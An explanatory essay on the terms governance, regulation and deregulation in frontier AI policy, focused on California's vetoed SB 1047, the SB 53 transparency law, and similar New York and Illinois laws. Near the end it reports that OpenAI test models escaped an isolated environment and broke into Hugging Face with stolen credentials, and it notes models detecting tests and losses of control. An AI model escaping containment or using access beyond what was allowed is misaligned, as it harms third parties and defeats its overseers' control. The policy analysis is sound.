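# Regulation, deregulation and the meaning of "governance" in frontier AI policy

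## What governance, regulation and deregulation mean

Frontier AI policy is public policy on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments disagree about how far the law should bind these companies. The European Union and California have passed laws that carry fines. Other governments have preferred guidelines or promises from the companies, or have left the matter to existing regulators. Nearly all of these governments call their approach "governance".

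"Governance" is so broad a term that it is close to useless for telling one policy from another. A minister who announces a governance framework may mean a statute or a web page. "Regulation" is narrower, though people also use it loosely, and "deregulation" covers at least three different acts, one of which removes no rule. Political scientists and lawyers had argued over these words for decades before large language models existed. The ambiguities they found recur in AI policy, where they often benefit someone.

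### Governance

For most of the twentieth century, "governance" was a formal synonym for "government". *The Concept of Governance in the Spirit of Capitalism* (Eagleton-Pierce, 2014) traces the word's revival to American business in the 1970s, when "corporate governance" became the phrase for how companies keep their managers in check, and then to the World Bank, which built a "governance agenda" from the 1980s. The bank's articles forbid it to interfere in politics, and the term "good governance" let it ask borrowing countries for independent courts and audited accounts without calling the request political. By the 1990s social scientists had also adopted the word, because they wanted a term for ruling that involved more people than the government.

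In 1996 the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes took stock in an article called *The New Governance*. He found the term "popular but imprecise" and counted six uses of it:

- The minimal state. Politicians who want less government talk of governance when they privatise, cut, or bring markets into public services. Rhodes borrows a colleague's phrase for this: "the acceptable face of spending cuts".
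- Corporate governance. This is the system by which a board directs and controls an organisation and answers to people outside it.
- The new public management. Reformers import private-sector methods such as performance targets, contracts and competition. Government should steer, on this view, and let others row.
- Good governance. The World Bank's version joins those management reforms to liberal democracy: an efficient civil service, the rule of law, a free press.
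- Socio-cybernetic systems. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback. Policy here is the joint result of many bodies acting on one another, none of which knows enough or has enough power to impose an outcome.
- Self-organising networks. Organisations that depend on one another run a field of policy largely by themselves.

These meanings of "governance" have so little in common that Robert Chrabąszcz used three different terms for the word when he translated Rhodes into Polish in *Nowe współzarządzanie publiczne*. He translated governance in general with a term that means roughly "joint management", corporate governance as "enterprise management", and good governance as "good ruling".

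Rhodes himself used "governance" to mean networks, whose members need each other's money, information or expertise to get anything done. Networks coordinate people through trust and cooperation, whereas markets use prices and hierarchies use orders. The number of networks in Britain grew because ministers created agencies, bypassed local councils and handed services to specialised bodies and public-private partnerships, and someone then had to manage the links between them. Rhodes had reservations about this, because a well-integrated network resists steering from the centre and makes its own policy, which leaves the government as one influence among several. Later critics doubted that much had changed. Jonathan Davies, whose work Eagleton-Pierce discusses, argued that the supposedly networked institutions look very much like the old hierarchies.

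In *Governance*, an essay first published in 2008, the German sociologist Claus Offe asked whether the word is the name of a scientific research programme or an "empty signifier", a word with so little fixed content that speakers can make it mean whatever they like. He thought part of the problem was that people use it in two incompatible ways. Some use it as a counter-term to government, meaning negotiation in place of command. Others use it as an umbrella term for every way of ruling, including command. Rhodes's definition is of the first kind, and most present-day usage is of the second. The second usage is so broad that business executives can ask for governance and mean patents, while charity workers can ask for it and mean human rights. It is also hard to say what would not count as governance. The political scientist Guy Peters, whom Eagleton-Pierce quotes, feared the word would become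 a tautology: "something happened and therefore governance occurred".

There is still a decent case for the broad term "governance", because a great deal of steering happens outside the state. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body, sets forestry standards that companies follow across borders. Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade government bonds, and those grades affect the governments that issue them. As the legal scholar Julia Black wrote in *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), anyone who ties the idea of rule to the state will find such arrangements "hard to understand, if indeed we recognise them at all". In practice, officials who think only of statutes will also miss other options.

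The argument is strong in frontier AI, where firms do most of the research. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) lists what firms have that governments lack: much of the expertise, the trade secrets, the details of data and model design, and the knowledge of which safeguards are feasible. A developer's decision to hold back a model can matter more than anything a parliament does that year, so the vocabulary of governance should cover such decisions.

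In its wide sense, governance is all the ways in which states, companies and others steer an activity, whether or not their rules are law. This sense is worth keeping for analysts who want to see everything that steers the activity. It is much less useful to a citizen who wants to know whether anyone can stop a company, because being told "we have a governance framework" doesn't answer that question.

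### Regulation

In one of the definitions scholars use most, the American sociologist Philip Selznick described regulation in 1985 as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency" over activities that the community values. This excludes control by trade associations and companies. It also excludes prohibition, and so most of the criminal law, because a community regulates activities it wants to keep, such as banking or air travel. By this definition, a licence to train very large models would be regulation, but a permanent ban on them would not.

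Black wanted a definition of regulation that did not need the state. She began with cybernetics, where control means keeping a system within some preferred part of its range of possible states. A controller must be able to set a standard, find out how things stand, and change behaviour when the two differ. But a village with strong opinions about noise has all three capacities, even though nobody designed those opinions. The word "control" also presumes success. Black therefore required intention but not success, and defined regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". Whoever makes the attempt has a standard or purpose to measure conduct against and at least a rough idea of the result they want, and they may use any of the controller's three capacities. On this account, a rule that everyone ignores is still regulation, though it is ineffective. A code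 that a large buyer imposes on its suppliers also counts as regulation.

In a 1998 reader, Robert Baldwin, Colin Scott and Christopher Hood distinguished three senses of regulation, each wider than the last. In the narrowest, regulation is an authoritative set of rules together with some mechanism for monitoring and promoting compliance. The second sense covers everything state agencies do to steer the economy. The third covers every mechanism of social control, including unintended ones and those that do not come from the state. The European Union's AI Act counts as regulation in all three senses. Subsidies for data centres count only in the second and third, and the disapproval of a researcher's colleagues counts only in the third. Black argued that the third sense has no boundary and is therefore of very little use to an analyst.

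Official bodies also defined regulation in different ways. Black reviewed government papers from the 1990s and found that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted all legal instruments that impose obligations on the private sector, even some administrative guidance, whether or not anyone enforced them. Canada and Australia used similar definitions. The British government's Better Regulation Taskforce counted any government measure meant to change behaviour, including taxes and subsidies. Oftel, then Britain's telecoms regulator, also counted market forces, so the two British bodies disagreed on whether regulation has to come from government.

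Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, tested whether scholars share a concept of regulation by looking at how they use the word. For each of six disciplines (business, economics, law, political science, public administration and sociology), they listed the twenty articles with the highest average citations per year among those published between 1970 and mid-2014 with "regulation" or a related word in the title. Some articles made more than one list, which left 109. They dropped eight, all from business journals, that were about how people regulate their emotions. Koop and Lodge each read the remaining 101 independently and asked the same sixteen questions of every article, including whether regulation must be intentional, whether it involves sanctions and whether a private body can do it. They recorded a yes, a no, or a "maybe" where the article neither included nor excluded the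 point.

Only 14 per cent of the 101 articles defined regulation, but they used the term far more uniformly than that figure suggests. All of them treated regulation as intentional, direct intervention in what somebody does. Public regulators featured in 96 per cent and binding standards in 98 per cent. Standard-setting was explicitly mentioned in 76 per cent, sanctions in 60 per cent and monitoring in 58 per cent.

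Koop and Lodge drew two definitions from these counts. The minimal one is "intentional intervention in the activities of a target population", which they concede hardly separates regulation from policy or governance. The fuller one describes a prototype, or most typical case, in which a public body sets binding standards for the economic activity of private firms, monitors them, and punishes breaches. Taxes, subsidies and disclosure requirements are less typical forms of regulation.

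No article in the sample excluded private regulators or non-binding standards. 35 per cent included private regulators, 41 per cent included non-binding standards, and the rest expressed no view. The agreement score for monitoring is low (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1) also because articles were silent on it, since only 2 per cent denied that regulation involves monitoring. The prototype therefore records what scholars mostly write about and cannot prove that a voluntary code is not regulation. Disciplines also differ on private regulators, which 80 per cent of the sociology articles allowed for, compared with 15 per cent of those in public administration. Two years later, Thomann (2017), in *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science*, still found a "notable diversity" of definitions within political science alone, and described a widening from government intervention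 to all forms of social control, including voluntary and self-regulation.

Prototypical regulation means binding standards from a public body that checks compliance and can punish breaches. This is still the best reference point for AI policy, because it is what both sides usually have in mind when they argue over whether to "regulate AI". Transparency laws are harder to classify. A statute that makes a developer publish its safety tests intervenes directly in publishing but only indirectly in safety, because it changes the conditions under which the company decides how careful to be but leaves the decision to the company.

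These terms are also hard to translate. Black warned that regulation "is not a concept that travels well". Many languages have no parallel word, even where the activity is familiar. French has two near-equivalents. *Réglementation* means rule-making, while a school of French political economists uses *régulation* for whatever keeps capitalism stable, intended or not. This usage affects the numbers above, since six of the eight articles in Koop and Lodge's sample that allowed for unintentional regulation came from that French tradition. The Chinese word *zhili*, usually translated as "governance", raises a similar difficulty.

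Much of AI policy falls between full regulation and no regulation at all. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and pledges that shape conduct but that no court or agency directly enforces. A voluntary commitment is a kind of soft law in which a company makes a public promise to a government, with no penalty attached to the promise itself if the company breaks it. Self-regulation means rules that an industry or a company writes and enforces for itself. In co-regulation, the law sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it. People call an approach light-touch when it has few binding duties, costs little to comply with and relies on companies' own controls.

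Even on generous definitions, it is doubtful that self-regulation by a single company counts as regulation. Black's definition concerns altering the behaviour of *others*. It easily covers a trade association that disciplines its members, but it covers a developer that writes rules for its own laboratory only if the board and the engineers are treated as separate parties. Of the 101 articles that Koop and Lodge read, 98 per cent did not address whether regulator and regulated must be separate. One that did, by Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham, included self-regulation at the level of an industry but excluded a firm's internal controls and self-audits.

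Much of the appeal of light-touch approaches comes from complaints about their opposite, "command and control", in which the state issues legal rules and backs them with penalties. Black lists the standard complaints: the rules may be the wrong instrument for the problem, officials know too little about the industry to design good rules or notice breaches, agencies implement the rules badly, companies have little wish to comply, and regulators may end up serving the companies. The complaint about knowledge is strongest in AI, for the reasons Schiff gives. Black also remarks that many critics of command and control attack a straw man, and that how far real regulation has these faults is an empirical question. That seems right, so anyone who objects to an AI bill on these grounds has to show that the bill has these faults.

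### Deregulation

Deregulation in the strict sense means removing, weakening or postponing binding rules. In AI debates, people also use the word for declining to make rules and for stopping another authority from making them.

US air travel is the textbook case of deregulation by repeal. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes. Federal safety rules stayed in force, so airlines remained among the most closely supervised businesses in the country. The act also barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, so "deregulation" here meant both removing federal rules and preventing states from replacing them.

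Refusing to legislate does not change existing law, whether a governor vetoes a bill or a government promises one and never introduces it. Companies remain bound by the rules that already applied to them, including general law on fraud, product liability and data protection, so defenders of the refusal can fairly say that nobody has deregulated anything. Critics can fairly respond that existing law fits a technology less and less well as the technology changes, so leaving the law as it is amounts to gradual deregulation.

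Scholars call lawmakers' inability to keep up with technology the pacing problem. In the standard example, which Schiff gives, European officials had worked on AI law for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, yet it caught them largely unprepared. This could be a reason to legislate sooner, before practices become entrenched, or to wait until the technology is stable enough for a definition to last.

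When one authority stops another from making rules, the main issue is who decides. Federal countries usually do this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If the higher authority replaces the rules it blocks with a national standard, regulation has moved up a level, but if it replaces them with nothing, there is a gap. Wanting only one set of rules for AI developers is consistent with wanting those rules to be strict.

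These differences affect what each side has to prove. A government that repeals a rule can point to what the rule cost and achieved, while one that declines to make a rule can argue only from forecasts and analogies with other industries. Calling both decisions "deregulation" makes it easy to treat evidence about repealing rules as evidence about declining to make them, which is not justified without further argument.

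A smaller state does not always mean fewer rules. British governments of the 1980s and 1990s sold off state-owned industries, but Rhodes recounts that regulation then replaced ownership as the preferred form of intervention, and ministers created ten major regulatory bodies. Scholars spent part of the 1980s debating whether to call such changes "deregulation" or "re-regulation". Black calls that debate "incredibly irritating and futile" and blames it on too narrow an idea of what regulation is.

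### "AI governance" and the frontier

Researchers who study AI mostly use "governance" as an umbrella term. Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, treats it as broader than policy and regulation. It can include mandatory laws, voluntary standards, industry norms, and the habits of design teams and individuals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes the field as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, build, deploy and use AI. It also gives the field an aim, to help the world choose what role advanced AI should have, which shows that "AI governance" is also the name of a profession with a purpose. Both definitions include law, so anyone who uses the word this way cannot coherently offer governance as an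 alternative to regulation.

Official texts vary more in how they use the word. In the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, "govern" is one of four things an organisation does about its own risks, along with mapping, measuring and managing them. This usage comes from corporate governance and does not involve regulation. The European Union's AI Act also has a chapter headed "Governance", but it covers the public bodies that supervise companies: the Commission's AI Office, a board of representatives from the member states, and the national authorities. This usage is close to "government" and presupposes regulation.

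Some politicians and executives contrast "governance" with regulation, using it to mean guidelines and company controls without a statute. This use is legitimate if the speaker makes it clear, but it misleads an audience that understands governance in the broad sense, which includes law, and takes the word as a promise of legislation. Black noticed a related use of "regulation", in which people apply the word to a private practice so that they can demand accountability, or whatever else is usually expected of regulation, without arguing for it. "Governance" can instead benefit the company being described, because calling an internal policy "governance" gives it some of the authority of public rules without the duties that come with them.

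A rule for frontier AI also needs a way to identify the models it covers. No court could apply a description like "the most capable models of the day", because the models that fit it keep changing. Legislators have therefore used a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model or its developer falls under the rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and the result by six. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is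 above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Such a number is attractive because a developer can work it out before training starts. But it is only a proxy for what people worry about, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that it may be an unstable one. American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. The other ways of drawing the line also have faults. A law that covers models at or above the level of the best existing ones will stop covering a dangerous model as soon as better models overtake it. A law that lists dangerous capabilities depends on tests that can detect them in advance, and how to build such tests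 is still an open question.

### Four questions for any rule

Because the labels are this loose, it is better to ask who writes a policy's rules, whether they are binding, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks them. Each question covers one part of the regulatory prototype. A policy can have some parts without the others, and the interesting disputes are nearly always about one part.

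A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A developer could publish the same framework, word for word, in each of the following legal settings.

| The duty to publish exists as | Who writes the rule? | Is it binding? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a company policy | the developer | on staff only, and the developer can change it | the developer, or an auditor it picks | criticism, perhaps resignations |
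| a pledge to governments | companies and governments together | no | journalists, researchers, rival companies | embarrassment |
| a co-regulatory code | experts and industry, under a duty set by law | the duty is; the code is one way to meet it | a public regulator | the regulator falls back on the law and its penalties |
| a statute | the legislature | yes | a public authority | fines or a court order |

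The first row is pure self-regulation. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in 2023, and other developers followed. Such a policy can be strict, and the company may well keep to it, but the people who would have to enforce it against the company's commercial interest work for the company. Even so, in the United States a false public statement about safety practices may count as deception under consumer law, so advertising the policy gives it a little legal force.

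At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Companies are under some pressure to keep this pledge, because breaking it would offend governments that may later write laws. But nobody has the job of checking whether they keep it, and the pressure is only as strong as governments' interest in the subject that year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the entry in the third row. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code describes one way to do so. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and others. A developer may refuse to sign the code, but it must then satisfy the regulator in some other way. This underlying legal duty distinguishes a co-regulatory code from a pledge, even when both involve producing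 the same document.

California's 2025 statute belongs in the last row, and it shows why the question about authorship needs care. The legislature required developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each developer writes most of its own framework, including how much risk is too much. A company with a vague framework could therefore comply in full, while one with a demanding framework risks penalties whenever it falls short. The law is binding, but much of the standard that the public authority enforces is self-regulation.

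The best argument for light-touch regulation concerns who checks on companies. Schiff reports a widespread view that regulation does not work without monitoring and real penalties, but weighs this against the cost. A corps of expert government auditors is expensive to build, and heavy supervision may slow useful work, in the worst case without preventing the harm. Companies that know their own systems may find cheaper ways to catch problems early. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone outside a company can tell if it has looked for problems.

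## California's vetoed safety bill and the transparency law that followed

California's legislature has twice passed bills meant to ensure that outsiders can tell whether a frontier developer has looked for dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Senate Bill 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, a year later.

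Both bills concern very large models that might help kill many people or cause enormous damage. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing it and to follow that plan.

### What each bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

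The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

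SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. Most of the law is about "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it deals with a model that evades the company's oversight.

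| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in certain cases | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety document | in place before training | published and followed by large developers |
| Dangerous model | no release if the risk is unreasonable | release allowed, with a transparency report |
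| Shutdown capability | required | not required |
| Outside audit | every year from 2026 | not required |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Customer checks by computing providers | required | not required |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | none |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

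The parts of the vetoed bill that the transparency law left out are mostly the ones that had drawn the most criticism. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the new liability for harm, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks. Developers worried about the liability because a court would have decided whether they had taken reasonable care, and could have compared their protocol with their competitors'. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

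SB 53 also set lower fines than SB 1047. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows fines without any such harm or threat, but caps them at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. It fines only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law.

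SB 53 kept whistleblower protection but narrowed it. SB 1047 would have protected any employee of a covered developer who told the authorities about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection is strong for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

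### Waiting for proof

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a bill aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

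These are reasonable objections, but they apply almost equally to the law he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also doesn't consider where a model is used. It is arguably less adaptable, too. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the threshold every year by regulation, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The real change was that SB 53 demanded less of companies, and an imperfect threshold does less damage when the companies above it only have to publish documents.

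A broader argument for waiting is that in 2024 nobody could point to a catastrophe that a frontier model had caused, so the burdens of a rule were certain and its benefits speculative. Rules also tend to stay in force after the facts behind them have changed. The Reason Foundation, a free-market group, approves of building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" in its defence of SB 53, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

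Opponents also feared that the bill would hurt small developers and open developers, which let anyone download their models. The fear was mostly misplaced for small developers, because a start-up that spent less than the cost thresholds had no duties as a developer. Open developers had a stronger objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's own control, but the duty of care extended to altered copies, so a company that released its model for download would have had to consider that others might remove its safeguards.

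Wiener answered that people already try to commit these crimes. He told KQED that the issue was whether to let large models make it easier to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon. The underlying argument is about timing. Waiting for proof is sensible when the first harms are small and visible, because lawmakers can learn from them, but it is a poor policy if the first clear proof might be a catastrophe or if the early warnings happen inside companies that don't have to tell anyone. Newsom accepted part of this argument, agreeing with Wiener in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

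But even a rule against a severe harm has to reduce the risk to be justified. A requirement that developers be able to shut down a model passes that test fairly easily. Compulsory audits were harder to defend in 2024, when auditors had no agreed way to measure whether a model was dangerous and might have certified only that a developer's paperwork was in order.

The dispute over whether to regulate models or uses is partly about who can comply. A rule on uses works well when a bank uses a model to assess loans, because the bank knows the context and can answer for the result. Such a rule does little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon, because that person is already ignoring the law. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if developers build such systems unsafely, later restrictions on their use will be unenforceable. That seems right for the most severe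 misuse. A rule on uses also doesn't cover a model that does damage in the laboratory before anyone has used it.

### The California report

The month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to work out a better approach. Li had publicly opposed the bill. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

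The report starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term used earlier by an international panel of AI experts. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared and it may be too late to do anything. Bommasani and colleagues have two replies.

One option is for policymakers to consider more kinds of evidence, such as simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to predict what it would do. The report cites tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products, and oil companies, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. It notes that AI companies need not have the same motives, but the comparison still illustrates that the company with the best evidence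 may also have the most to lose by publishing it.

They also reply that lawmakers can pass laws that produce evidence. Developers would publish how they test their models, employees could report dangers without retaliation, outside researchers could examine models without fear of being sued, and companies would report incidents. Such rules are useful whichever side is right about the danger. Lawmakers would have grounds to leave the industry alone if the reports showed few problems, and could otherwise design stricter rules around actual events.

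The report also found that evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one comparison, and several companies had warned that their next models might give real help to people trying to make weapons. Models could often detect that they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

The report called its approach "trust but verify". SB 53 adopted much of the part that relies on trusting developers, along with the whistleblower protection and the incident reports, but little of the verification. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and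 the attorney general's suspicions.

### Regulation or a light touch

Newsom was willing to call SB 53 regulation. In the announcement by the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said that the state could "establish regulations" while its AI industry thrived. The same document calls the law "commonsense guardrails", a friendlier term that commits him to less. His formal letter to the Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), describes the "governance" of advanced AI as something the state will oversee. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that he said on another occasion that the bill "does a little, not enough".

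Critics of state AI laws also talk of regulation, but to argue against it. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, describe the bills of California and other Democratic states as "costly regulations" that would derail the technology. The Reason Foundation, which shares many of their instincts, praises SB 53 for its light touch, because it sets no rigid technical requirements and doesn't require approval before release.

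SB 53 is regulation in the core sense because the legislature wrote its binding duties. It is also light-touch, because each developer writes most of its own standard and oversight is weak. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no inspectors and no power to block a model's release. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine for a breach. SB 1047 would have been stricter on all these points. Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but a court could have found a protocol inadequate.

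### The first year

SB 53 came into force in January 2026. As Lawfare points out, its publication requirements formalised what a few developers were already doing. But a large developer can no longer quietly abandon its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The number of incidents companies have reported is not public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. As a result, the evidence the law was meant to generate has so far been available mainly to a few officials.

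SB 53 did not cover the most important incident of the year. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold.

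Under the law, an incident counts only if someone dies or is injured after a theft of the model or a loss of control over it, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrably makes a catastrophe more likely. An autonomous break-in with no casualties and less than $1 billion of damage will usually meet none of these conditions.

SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, to include any case in which a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, but it would have had 72 hours to decide whether to report. Pho writes that Wiener thinks Newsom should have gone with the original draft. That is plausible for reporting but less so for prevention, because SB 1047's ban on risky models applied to release and use, with an exception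 for training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. Only the general duty of care would have applied to the test itself.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both rely on general law much older than SB 53. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that the company had told the attorney general it lost control of agents more than 80 times. The state seeks a fine of $2,500 per violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*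 reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about waiting. Opponents of new statutes can point out that existing law reached a case that the AI-specific law missed. Supporters can reply that existing law did so four months later, after a formal investigation. The 80 losses of control are the kind of warning that SB 53 was meant to reveal.

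In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues still consider SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to get fuller information on serious incidents, build up independent testing, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of them also worked on the California Report, so they are partly assessing their own work.

### Who wanted the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In AI, the usual charge is that the largest companies welcome safety rules because they can afford lawyers and their smaller rivals cannot.

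The positions companies took on SB 1047 do not fit well with the idea that the bill favored the biggest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in their smaller rivals. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, supported it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Newsom was worried about the burden on the state's leading companies.

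SB 53 is a better candidate. Anthropic endorsed it, and its duties resemble what Anthropic already did, so complying requires little extra work. But three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill (California Legislature, 2025). The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts small companies from the most demanding duties, so the law does little to hinder most of Anthropic's rivals.

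Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature watered down SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away safety and liability provisions. This version of the capture charge fits the record better, because the duties that SB 53 dropped from the vetoed bill were the expensive ones.

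OpenAI's reasons for later changing its position are harder to judge. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to toughen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had once fought. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security. A cynic would say that OpenAI had to pay for such monitoring anyway and wanted its competitors to pay too. It may also have hoped that the attorney general would treat it more leniently. Neither motive makes the proposal a bad one, since it would close a gap that the attack had exposed. Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes by its own models, so the problem was not unique to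 OpenAI.

California also has financial and personal ties to its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That gives the state a reason to regulate the companies lightly. It is also evidence against the prediction that any binding rule would drive the industry away, though weak evidence, because SB 53 costs companies little to comply with. Experts also move between policy work, the companies and the state government. Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic. One of the advisers to the November review has gone to OpenAI, and one of its writers to the Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field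 with so few specialists, and they don't prove regulatory capture, but they are a good reason to want checks by people with no stake in the companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was narrowed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

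The New York and Illinois laws share California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its requirements for published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) sets out where the newer laws are stricter. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

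The most important addition is in Illinois, which requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to Dunne, no other American jurisdiction requires this. An annual audit was one of the heavier duties in SB 1047, but California dropped it after the veto.

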